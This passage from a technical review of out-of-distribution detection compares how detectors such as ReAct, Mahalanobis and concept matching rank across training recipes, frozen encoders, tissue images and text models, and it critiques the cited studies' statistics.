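These shares also depend on the test data. When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, the pairing's share rose to 33.4% and OOD type's share fell to about 7%. All the detectors struggle on near-OOD images, so including them hides how much the detectors differ elsewhere. Leaving out the far-OOD sets instead lowered the pairing's share to 16.5%.

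The difference between networks was often greatest on the extreme and synthetic images, which should be easy to detect. A detector that works well on subtle shifts can therefore fail on handwritten digits after the training recipe changes. The researchers suggest that the last layer may have lost the simple visual information needed to recognize such images. GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, did comparatively well on these sets.

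### Specialist and generalist detectors

ReAct is a detector that can fail under some training recipes. It caps unusually high activations before computing a score from the classifier's output. This works well on a plainly trained network, where OOD images produce more uneven activations than ID images do. The table gives FPR@95 (lower is better) for ReAct and MaxLogit on photographs of plants and animals.

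| Training recipe | MaxLogit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct was by far the better of the two detectors on the plain network but the worse one on the network trained with TorchVision 2, where its error rate was close to the 95% that random scoring would give. The newer recipes made the feature vectors shorter and less varied, and largely removed the uneven activations that ReAct exploits. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations near zero was more than a hundred times that of the plain network.

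The researchers call ReAct and SCALE, which both reshape activations, specialists. SCALE still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, at 5.15, but its results varied widely from network to network. GRAM came second at 6.54 and was far more consistent. Its average AUROC was only 0.017 lower than on the plain network, which makes it a generalist. Nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis were also fairly stable. In a small check on four Vision Transformers, these detectors were again more robust than those that reshape activations.

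They suspect that developers tuned the specialist detectors, perhaps unintentionally, to plainly trained ResNets, since most benchmarks use those networks. If so, detectors that suit a particular network would score higher on a benchmark that uses only that network.

The stable detectors include a local one, nearest neighbours, and a global one, relative Mahalanobis. They are more likely to be interchangeable than ReAct and GRAM, but two stable detectors can still perform differently, for example if one scores 0.90 on every network and the other scores 0.80.

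### Neural collapse

If the features determine which detector works, we should be able to choose a detector by measuring some property of the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with 20 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). They trained VGG-13, a small convolutional network, with three different methods, and also fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer. Their ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As in the ResNet-50 study, all the networks are classifiers trained on the ID classes, not frozen foundation models.

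They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. On VGG-13, the leading detectors for near shifts were usually Energy and MaxLogit, which use the classifier's output. For far shifts, they were usually detectors based on feature geometry, such as CTM, which measures the angle between an input's features and the class means. On the transformer, the leading detectors for middle and far shifts were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID data.

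Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these changes to neural collapse, a pattern that often emerges late in the training of a classifier. It has four parts:

1. The features of each class contract around the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With three classes, they are 120 degrees apart.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
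4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

No real network collapses perfectly, so the first three parts are matters of degree. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use eight measures of them. The measure for the first part is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks a pseudo-inverse (a form of inverse that also works when some variances are zero), and C is the number of classes. Take two classes with a single feature, means of −3 and +3, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each class. The variance is 0.09 within classes and 9 between them, so the measure is 0.09/9/2 = 0.005. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be 0.5. Lower values mean stronger collapse. The other seven measures deal with the lengths and angles of the class means and weight vectors, and with how well the two line up.

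Collapse can make some detectors more alike. If each weight vector is the same multiple of its class mean and the classifier has no other terms, the score for class c is proportional to

‖h‖ cos θ_c

where h is the feature vector measured from the overall mean and θ_c is its angle to the mean of class c. MaxLogit uses the largest of these values, while a detector like CTM uses only the largest cosine. The two would rank inputs identically if all feature vectors had the same length. When the weights and means point in different directions, this relationship breaks down. Strong collapse may also remove information that a detector needs, in which case the agreement between detectors is of little use.

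Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether collapse is related to detector rankings by comparing pairs of trained configurations. For each pair, they calculated how much the collapse measures differed and how much the detector rankings differed. The correlation between these two differences ranged from 0.31 to 0.68 on VGG-13, depending on the training method, and was 0.59 on the transformer. Networks with similar collapse measures therefore tended to have similar detector rankings.

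This correlation does not show that collapse causes the change in rankings. A second experiment altered the features directly, using principal component analysis to keep only the directions with the most ID variance. On the convolutional networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not enough to put it among the leading detectors. On the transformer, the largest gain came from using separate directions for each predicted class. Changing the features without retraining the network can help some detectors more than others, but this filter changes more than collapse.

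### Predicting a shortlist of detectors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then asked whether the collapse measures could identify good detectors for a new network. They tried to predict a leading group rather than a single winner, because several detectors often perform about equally well. The group consisted of detectors that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one or from each other.

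They fitted one logistic regression per detector to the VGG-13 results. Each regression uses the eight collapse measures, the ID dataset and whether the shift is near, middle or far to estimate the probability that the detector belongs to the leading group. The shortlist contains every detector with a probability above 0.5. They then applied the regressions, without refitting, to a different convolutional network, ResNet-18.

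The result is measured as regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all the detectors. AUGRC is the number of failures a detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. The best fixed choice was to use CTM every time.

| Shift | Regret with the shortlist | Regret with CTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
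| Middle | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

Knowing which dataset was used improved these predictions only a little. Without it, regret rose only to 1.45, 1.44 and 0.40, so the collapse measures and the distance of the shift are evidently informative together.

The size of the reduction is harder to interpret, because the comparison favours the shortlist. The shortlist's regret is the regret of its best detector, while CTM is a single detector. Suppose a shortlist has three detectors with regrets of 0, 3 and 6. Its regret is 0, but an operator who picks one of the three at random has an expected regret of 3. The real shortlists contained 4.2 to 6.5 detectors on average, and an operator with no OOD data cannot tell which is best. A fixed shortlist of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

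The method also requires knowing how far the OOD inputs will be from the ID data, which operators often can't predict. It standardises the collapse measures within each architecture, so applying it to a new architecture requires several trained networks of that architecture, not just the one in use. Among detectors that use only the classifier's output, the shortlist did worse than the best fixed choice on far shifts, with a regret of 4.99 compared with 3.77.

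The reasons behind the predictions are not entirely clear. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that detectors based on class means or decision boundaries improve as features collapse. But their regressions favour fDBD, a decision-boundary detector, when the weights and class means are poorly aligned. They note that each coefficient is one part of a combination of related measures, so its sign may not have a simple meaning.

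The method was fitted to convolutional networks and was not tested on transformers or self-supervised backbones. To use it with a frozen backbone such as DINOv3, an operator would first need class labels to calculate the class means and a trained classifier whose weights can be compared with those means, and a label-free detector has neither.

They conclude that OOD detection depends more on the representation than on the design of the score. Their results support a strong influence of the representation but don't show that the score is unimportant, since a method for choosing detectors would be pointless if all of them worked equally well.

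### A frozen encoder on photographs and tissue

The third experiment is closer to Barkley and colleagues' setting because it uses frozen pretrained models. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested four CLIP-family encoders on both ordinary photographs and microscope images of tissue. Each encoder stays the same, so any change in the ranking of detectors comes from the images. They tested a fifth encoder, made for biomedical images, on tissue only.

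The ID photographs come from 100 ImageNet classes. In NCT-CRC, the main tissue set, five kinds of colorectal tissue, including muscle, fat and tumour, are ID, and three other kinds are OOD. CRC-VAL has the same kinds of tissue from other patients and scanners, and GCHTID has stomach tissue. Each test compares 250 ID images with 250 OOD images.

The nine detectors include concept matching, which compares an image with the names of the ID classes and counts it as unusual if no name matches clearly better than the others. Mahalanobis distance here uses class labels and one shared covariance. SMAP, one of four detectors that Wisell and Sekeh propose, also uses Mahalanobis distance, but with a separate covariance for each group of similar classes. It also adds a term based on an automatically generated caption. The AUROCs below are for CLIP ViT-B/16, the main encoder in the study.

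| Detector | Plants and animals (OOD for ImageNet) | NCT-CRC | CRC-VAL | GCHTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.405 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 | 0.677 | 0.514 |
| Concept matching | 0.977 | 0.312 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.535 |
| SMAP | 0.929 | 0.781 | 0.680 | 0.542 |

Concept matching's AUROC fell from 0.977 on photographs to 0.312 on NCT-CRC. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores familiar tissue as more unusual than unfamiliar tissue. Chance can't explain a value this low, since random scores on 250 images of each kind would give 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.026. Mahalanobis was slightly worse than concept matching on photographs but scored 0.796 on NCT-CRC, and the other density detectors scored between 0.751 and 0.788.

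In a hypothetical case of inversion, a tumour image resembles the descriptions of both tumour and normal tissue, so the highest of its five class probabilities is only 0.21. An image of mucus, which is OOD, happens to match the description of fat, and its highest probability is 0.23. Concept matching therefore scores the mucus as more likely to be ID than the tumour. Mahalanobis distance ignores the class names and compares the mucus with real ID images, so it can still detect that the mucus is OOD.

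Reversing the sign of the concept-matching score would raise its AUROC to 0.688 on NCT-CRC but lower it to 0.023 on the photographs. The operator would therefore have to know in advance that the detector was inverted.

The failure was less dramatic on the other general-purpose encoders. These are the results on NCT-CRC.

| Encoder | MSP | Concept matching | Energy | Mahalanobis | SMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
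| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.299 | 0.312 | 0.436 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.493 | 0.521 | 0.604 | 0.863 | 0.849 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.848 | 0.876 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 0.566 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.812 | 0.857 |

On NCT-CRC, inversion is clear only for CLIP ViT-B/16, although Wisell and Sekeh describe it as a pattern across encoders. With the other encoders, the weak detectors are near chance or moderately above it. The density detectors, however, lead by a wide margin on this tissue with all of these encoders.

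The two CLIP models also differ in size. Every detector in the table did better with the larger ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/16, as version (a) of the claim predicts. The gap between Mahalanobis and concept matching fell from 0.484 to 0.342, which fits version (b), but it is still large enough to rule out version (c) for this pair of detectors. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gap would keep shrinking.

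### An encoder trained on biomedical images

With CLIP ViT-B/16, no detector got far above chance on the stomach tissue dataset GCHTID, so Wisell and Sekeh call it a difficulty ceiling. Their test of BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and captions, suggests that the ceiling was partly due to the encoder.

| Encoder, on GCHTID | MSP | Concept matching | Energy | Mahalanobis | SMAP |
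|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.514 | 0.535 | 0.542 |
| BiomedCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.600 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.592 | 0.623 |

All five detectors improved, and the best AUROC rose from 0.542 to 0.756. Both image encoders have the same ViT-B/16 design, so the improvement cannot come from a larger network. This is good evidence that better features can improve detection beyond what is possible by changing the detector alone.

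The choice of detector also became more important. Both detectors performed poorly with CLIP, which hid the difference between them, and Mahalanobis was 0.021 ahead of Energy. With BiomedCLIP's better representation, Energy was 0.164 ahead.

With BiomedCLIP, Energy and concept matching both beat Mahalanobis and SMAP on stomach tissue, which contradicts Wisell and Sekeh's statement that the ordering of the detectors did not change and the density detectors remained the strongest. On colorectal tissue, they report 0.888 for concept matching, ahead of Mahalanobis at 0.856 and just behind SMAP at 0.896. One explanation is that BiomedCLIP has learned to match tissue names to images, so comparing an image with those names becomes useful again. Density detectors may therefore be a good default when an encoder has learned little about a domain, but they are not the best choice for every encoder.

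### Measuring which detectors work

SABRE itself is a system for choosing among detectors. One language model picks up to three detectors for each image, a second summarises their results, and a third helps to learn from past mistakes. The system weights each detector by its AUROC, A, on labelled images from the new domain:

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A perfect detector has a weight of 1, and any detector at or below chance has a weight of 0. In the reported NCT-CRC run with CLIP ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis got a weight of 0.48, while MSP, Energy and both detectors based on concept matching got 0.

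On NCT-CRC, the system reached an AUROC of 0.763. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 0.766, so the language model's choices did not improve detection. Using all nine detectors gave 0.686 without weights and 0.787 with them. The weights helped because they removed the inverted detectors from the average. The best single detector scored slightly higher, at 0.799.

Wisell and Sekeh found that as few as 50 labelled images were enough to identify the four failing detectors. But the sample has to include OOD images from the new domain, which many operators won't have. An operator who does have them could also use them to pick one good detector, without using language models.

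### How far density detectors agree

On NCT-CRC with CLIP ViT-B/16, the five density detectors differ by at most 0.045, while Mahalanobis and concept matching differ by 0.484. This suggests a narrower version of the claim, that detectors become interchangeable only within the density family. Barkley and colleagues' results would fit this version, because ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis both measure how an input relates to the distribution of ID features, and neither uses class names or a classifier's output.

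SABRE provides only weak support for this version. Four of its five density detectors are variants of one design and use the same method to stabilise the covariance. The rank correlation between their scores, Kendall's τ, ranges from 0.72 to 0.99. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.72 means two detectors put 86% of pairs of images in the same order. Similar designs would be expected to give similar results. The study also includes neither a nearest-neighbour detector nor a diffusion-based one like ReSCOPED, so it cannot show whether local and global detectors agree on tissue.

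Even these similar detectors sometimes score differently. With CLIP ViT-L/14 on photographs of textures, Mahalanobis scored 0.961, while MMCA, one of the four variants, scored 0.804. MMCA adds a penalty when an image's caption and its visual features point to different groups of classes, and this penalty may have lowered its score. SMAP, which has the same density term but no such penalty, scored 0.928.

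Rozumnyi and colleagues found wide differences between Mahalanobis detectors on DINOv3-7B. None of those detectors used captions, so captions can't explain the differences. How closely density-based detectors agree therefore also depends on how each one prepares the features, even on a very large backbone.

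## Which measurable properties of features predict detection

An operator with no OOD inputs can still measure the ID features, and could use them to compare backbones if some property of those features predicted how well detection would work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with measures of neural collapse in classifiers. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz looked for such a property in modern pretrained image backbones in *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (2025), which they revised and renamed *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* in March 2026.

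In a test of class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on 22 public networks, with ImageNet-1K as ID and five OOD sets that included NINCO and SSB-hard, the average FPR@95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%, with ID as the positive class. Classification accuracy was again a poor predictor of this rate. A Large Vision Transformer with 83.6% accuracy had the lowest rate, 25.3%, while DeiT3 Large, a Vision Transformer trained with a different recipe, had 85.7% accuracy but a rate of 36.6%.

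Relative Mahalanobis did better than plain Mahalanobis on 15 of the 22 networks. It cut the rate from 56.5% to 36.7% on a network trained only on the larger ImageNet-21k, but raised it from 33.8% to 41.4% on frozen DINOv2. Even closely related detectors can therefore rank backbones differently.

### Why narrow directions can carry the signal

In label-free Mahalanobis distance, each direction's term, yᵢ²/vᵢ, averages 1 on the ID data, however wide the direction is. With 512 features, the nine widest directions therefore contribute only 9 of the average ID score of 512.

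Suppose features are Gaussian and OOD inputs have the same mean as ID inputs but 20% more variance in every direction. A detector can score an input by summing its squared deviations from the ID mean, each divided by the ID variance in that direction. Over the nine widest directions, this sum averages 9 for ID inputs and 10.8 for OOD inputs, but its ID standard deviation is 4.2, so the AUROC is only about 0.60. Over the other 503 directions, the sum averages 503 for ID inputs and about 604 for OOD inputs, with an ID standard deviation of 32, and the AUROC is about 0.98. Each direction is equally informative in this example, so the narrow directions give a higher AUROC only because there are more of them.

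In real features, too, low-variance directions can be more useful for detection than high-variance ones. In the network that Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions with the most variance held about 70% of the total but detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.941 for the other 503 directions. Low-variance directions can also be more informative individually. *MaRS* reports that over 90% of the variance in the residual features it scores lies in fewer than a third of the directions, and that the ratio of OOD deviation to ID variance was 1.64 times as large in the remaining directions.

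Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found the CIFAR-100 signal in the 120 directions with the most variance. Training can change how much the other directions interfere. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, they measured AUROCs on a pretrained Vision Transformer of 0.672 for Mahalanobis and 0.799 for the relative version. After fine-tuning, these rose to 0.944 and 0.931, so the gap between the detectors shrank from 0.127 to 0.013 with no increase in model size. They suggest that fine-tuning removed features that ID and OOD images had in common, which left little for the relative version's subtraction to cancel.

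Janiak and colleagues measured the separation along each direction, which is the average of that direction's term on OOD data minus its average on ID data. One Vision Transformer detected OOD inputs best with only the narrower half of its directions. Large separations did not guarantee good detection. In BEiTv2, another image transformer, the version with larger separations detected no better than the other version, and sometimes worse. A few extreme OOD inputs can make the average large while most OOD inputs stay below the threshold.

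### Local intrinsic dimensionality and spectral slope

Since separation requires OOD data and is unreliable anyway, Janiak and colleagues turned to properties of the ID features alone. One is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many independent directions the data vary in around a point z. If r₁, r₂, …, r_k are the distances from z to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, then

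LID(z) = −k / [log(r₁/r_k) + log(r₂/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k)]

The formula measures how much closer the nearer neighbours are than the k-th. If points are spread evenly along a line, halving the radius around z leaves half of the neighbours inside. On a plane it leaves a quarter, and in 20 dimensions about one in a million. Half of the 100 nearest neighbours in 20 dimensions are therefore at more than about 97% of the distance of the hundredth, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and LID is high. Janiak and colleagues average LID over the dataset, with k between 10 and 100.

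The other property is the slope of the within-class spectrum. Take the covariance of the features around their own class means, list the variances from widest direction to narrowest, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log vᵢ ≈ a + s·i

The slope s is negative. If each direction has 1% less variance than the one before it, s is about −0.01, and over 768 directions the variance falls roughly 2,000-fold.

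The product of the two properties, LID × |s|, predicted detection well enough, although neither property did so alone. The rank correlation between this product and detection performance was 0.85 for class-conditional Mahalanobis, 0.74 for the label-free version and 0.72 for the relative version. Backbones with a lower product generally accepted fewer OOD images. Computing the product for a new backbone requires ID data and class labels, but no OOD data.

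Three invented backbones show what the product rewards.

| Backbone | LID | Slope | LID × \|s\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −0.010 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | −0.005 | 0.20 |
| C | 40 | −0.010 | 0.40 |

Janiak and colleagues explain the product as a trade-off. When features are locally simple, as in A, an OOD input can stand out in only a few directions, so the classes must be compact, which the researchers associate with a steep slope. Locally rich features, as in B, provide extra directions that help isolate OOD inputs, so the classes can be looser.

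This explains why A and B could do equally well but not why C should do worse, since C has both the rich features and the steep slope that are supposed to help. The slope is also an odd measure of compactness, because multiplying every feature by 10 makes the classes ten times as wide but leaves the slope unchanged.

The revised study contains what may be a better explanation. It writes the Mahalanobis score as the squared length of the deviation times a stretch factor W:

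W = p₁/v₁ + p₂/v₂ + … + pₘ/vₘ

Here pᵢ is the share of the squared deviation that lies along direction i. If two directions have variances 1 and 0.01, a deviation entirely along the first has W = 1, and one of the same length along the second has W = 100. So when the spectrum is steep, ID scores can vary greatly with the direction of the deviation. Widely spread ID scores would require a high threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs, and more OOD inputs would fall below it. On this account, a shallow slope is an advantage in itself, with no trade-off needed.

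### What a correlation across backbones leaves open

Janiak and colleagues reached the high correlation of 0.85 by combining measures from a long list. They computed about ten summaries of the spectrum, including effective rank, for each of three covariance matrices, along with two measures of dimensionality. These give about 60 possible products of one spectral measure and one dimensionality measure. With 22 backbones, the best of 60 unrelated measures would typically reach a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6 by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain 0.85, but the correlation would probably be lower on a new set of backbones.

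The 22 backbones are also not independent. Six are versions of EVA02, and five are Vision Transformers trained with the same recipe, augreg. The evidence is closer to a comparison of seven families than of 22 separate networks.

The product might predict detection partly because it reflects model size through the number of features. The slope is a change per direction, so it depends on the number of directions. The same 2,000-fold drop in variance gives a slope of −0.020 over the 384 features of a Small Vision Transformer and −0.0075 over the 1,024 features of a Large one. Larger networks also tend to detect better for other reasons.

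All the networks used ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset, so it is unclear whether the product would rank them correctly for tissue images or text. The product also does not rank detectors. The performance of the three Mahalanobis variants correlates with different individual properties. The relative version correlates mainly with the spread within classes, and the label-free version mainly with the overall spread and the separation between class means. A backbone whose feature geometry suits one variant may therefore suit another less well.

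A correlation across backbones does not show that changing the product would change detection. Testing that requires altering the features of a single backbone, for example by rescaling them.

### Rescaling the length of feature vectors

Feature length explains many failures of Mahalanobis distance, so it is a natural property to alter. Müller and Hein compared a SwinV2 transformer with an augreg Vision Transformer. SwinV2 had higher classification accuracy (87.1% against 84.5%) but accepted 58.2% of NINCO images as in-distribution, while the Vision Transformer accepted 31.3%.

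If the feature vectors of a class were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would all be nearly equal. The lengths varied widely on SwinV2, both within and between classes, but came close to the Gaussian pattern on the augreg network. On SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them.

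This also explains why a Mahalanobis detector can classify a plain black image as in-distribution. An image with little variation tends to produce weak activations and therefore a short feature vector.

Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length 1, lowered the false-positive rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2. Across 44 networks and five OOD sets, the average rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 networks improved. Two of the three exceptions were augreg networks, whose feature vectors already had well-behaved lengths.

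Janiak and colleagues generalise this to

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖ᵇ

which keeps the direction of z and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖¹⁻ᵇ. The table shows what happens to two vectors of length 4 and 16.

| b | Vector of length 4 | Vector of length 16 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 256 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Setting b = 0 gives ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and b = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce differences in the length of feature vectors without removing them, negative values exaggerate these differences, and values above 1 reverse the order of the lengths. The means and covariance are refitted after rescaling. The best b varied widely between backbones and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative.

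### Choosing b without OOD data

In the 2025 version, Janiak and colleagues predicted b with a regression on ID measurements, but they trained it on results from other OOD sets. The revised version by Janiak and colleagues uses ID data only:

1. For each b on a grid, rescale the ID vectors and compute P(b) = LID × |s|.
2. Average the values of P at the two ends of the grid.
3. Among the other values of b, choose the one whose P is farthest from that average.

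Suppose P is 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.22 at b = −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The two end values average 0.21, and 0.31 is farthest from that average, so the rule selects b = 0.5. If the curve dipped in the middle instead, the rule would select the lowest point. In practice most curves rise and then fall, so the rule usually selects the maximum.

That is the reverse of the pattern across backbones, where a lower product went with better detection. An operator who relied on that pattern and chose b to make the product small would usually be going against the rule. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of curve occur, and relate them to how much the logarithm of the Mahalanobis score varies over ID data. For each backbone, they fitted a formula based on LID and the spectrum to this variation. The rank correlation between the formula's values and the variation, over different values of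 b, had a median of about 0.54 and an interquartile range of 0.67. Since correlations cannot exceed 1, at least a quarter of the backbones must have had a correlation of 0.33 or less.

Choosing b has little practical benefit over Mahalanobis++. Over 21 backbones, the average FPR@95 was 40.4% with b = 0, 37.6% with b = 1 and 37.2% with the chosen b. The chosen b beat both fixed settings on ten backbones, tied with the better one on four and did worse than at least one on seven. On EVA02 Large, the chosen b raised FPR@95 from 37.0% with b = 0 to 40.2%. Most of the gain comes from controlling length at all, and an operator without OOD data would lose little by using b = 1.

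### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis by model size

The same study provides an independent check on whether detectors converge as backbones grow, because it reports results for both Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, a local detector. Unlike in Barkley and colleagues' experiments, the networks below are fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K and the Mahalanobis detector uses class labels. The figures are FPR@95 averaged over the five OOD sets.

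| Backbone | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Detector gap (last two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Small | 57.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 2.8 |
| ViT Base | 53.7% | 47.7% | 35.7% | 12.0 |
| ViT Large | 44.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 9.0 |
| DeiT3 Base | 56.7% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 0.6 |
| DeiT3 Large | 58.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.7 |
| CLIP Base | 49.0% | 32.5% | 33.5% | 1.0 |
| CLIP Large | 45.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 0.4 |

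From Base to Large, the gap between nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis fell by 3 points on ViT and hardly changed on DeiT3 and CLIP, where it was already tiny. The fall on ViT is doubtful evidence that the two detectors are converging. Nearest neighbours accepted 1.34 times as many OOD images as Mahalanobis on Base and 1.36 times as many on Large, so the gap shrank only because both detectors made fewer errors. When the comparison starts from ViT Small, the gap grows.

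On the three Large networks, MSP still accepted 15 to 22 percentage points more of the OOD images than the better of the other two detectors. This is clear evidence against version (c), but not against a narrower claim about detectors that use features.

Müller and Hein's results cover more sizes and add Mahalanobis++. All of these networks were pretrained on larger datasets before fine-tuning. ConvNeXtV2 is a convolutional network.

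| Backbone | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Gap to Mahalanobis | Gap to Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 41.6% | 32.5% | 28.6% | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Base | 31.2% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 30.8% | 27.8% | 18.8% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| ViT Base, augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| ViT Large, augreg | 50.6% | 21.0% | 23.9% | 29.6 | 26.7 |
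| DeiT3 Base | 40.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| DeiT3 Large | 35.0% | 34.9% | 30.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| CLIP Base | 35.6% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| CLIP Large | 29.9% | 28.2% | 22.4% | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| CLIP Huge | 31.2% | 27.1% | 22.0% | 4.1 | 9.2 |

Two detectors can perform similarly because one of them has a fault that is easy to fix. With plain Mahalanobis, the gap between detectors on ConvNeXtV2 falls from 9.1 to 6.2 to 3.0 as the network grows, but the last drop is mostly due to Mahalanobis getting worse. With Mahalanobis++, the gap on the Large network is 12.0, about as wide as on the Tiny one. On DeiT3, normalising the features opens a gap of several points between Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, which seem interchangeable without it.

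The two studies also disagree about the augreg networks. Janiak and colleagues found gaps of 12.0 and 9.0 points, and Müller and Hein found 28.6 and 29.6. The Base network had an accuracy of 78.5% in one study and 84.5% in the other, so the studies probably used different weights or prepared the images differently. A 3-point change with model size is small compared with the difference between the studies.

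### Which layer to read

Most of these studies take features from the last layer before the classifier. Earlier layers keep more detail about texture and colour, which could help with some shifts. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested single intermediate layers of several image encoders without training on the ID classes. These layers gave, at best, small and inconsistent gains over the last layer. Combining several of them with the last layer helped more, but the benefit depended on the model.

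Medical images can be an exception. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applied concept matching at every layer of an encoder that matches images with text. Early layers gave the strongest results on microscope images of tissue, and the best depth varied with the type of medical image. So when concept matching failed on tissue in Wisell and Sekeh's tests, some of the useful information may have been in the encoder but no longer easy to read from its final vector.

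An operator could tune a weight for each layer on sample OOD data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the best weights differed between OOD sets, so weights tuned for one shift may not suit another. Its detector therefore estimates everything from ID data and keeps one fixed configuration. *MM++* (2026) also avoids OOD data. It always keeps the last layer, selects a few informative intermediate layers and joins their features into one vector before computing distances.

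### How to combine token vectors

The usual way to pool (combine) a text's token vectors is to average them, but this can erase the difference between ID and OOD text before any detector is applied. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token sequences. ID sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so Mahalanobis distance on the averages cannot separate them.

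The detector replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a query vector w and gives more weight to tokens whose dot product with w is large. With w = (1, 1) and the usual softmax weights, the ID tokens have products of 2 and −2 and get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). The OOD tokens both have a product of 0, so they get equal weights and still average to (0, 0). The two kinds of sequence are now easy to tell apart. The method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance when all weights are equal and there are as many queries as features.

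Hofmann and colleagues tested it on PEGASUS, a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles, with other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD data. They took token vectors from either the encoder, which processes the article, or the decoder, which writes the summary. The table gives average FPR@95.

| Token vectors from | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
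| Encoder | 60.6% | 39.7% | 4.7% |
| Decoder | 39.0% | 41.5% | 16.3% |

With the same model, Mahalanobis beat nearest neighbours by 21 points on the encoder's vectors but trailed by 2.5 on the decoder's. Where the features were read therefore determined both which detector won and by how much. The advantage of learned pooling is not always so large. On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD lowered the rate only to 70.4%, from 77.1% for the best earlier detector.

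In models that generate text from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, so it is an alternative to the average. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared the average, the maximum of each feature and the last token, with Mahalanobis distance as the detector. The last token worked best, especially in a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard model's last token had an average detection result of 44.8% over eight test sets, against 39.4% for the last token of the pretrained model. Guard models usually learn their task through a classifier attached to the last token, which may be why its vector is so useful in these models.

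Barkley and colleagues gave both detectors the same averaged Qwen3 vectors, so the detectors' close agreement on text can't show what the averaging removed. ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis would also agree on the two-token sequences above, each with an AUROC of about 0.5.

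## Why some shifts are invisible to every detector on the same features

A detector works only with the feature vector, so no detector can catch a shift if ID and OOD inputs have the same features. If the features differ but the ID data don't indicate where, a rule that separates them exists, but identifying it requires OOD examples.

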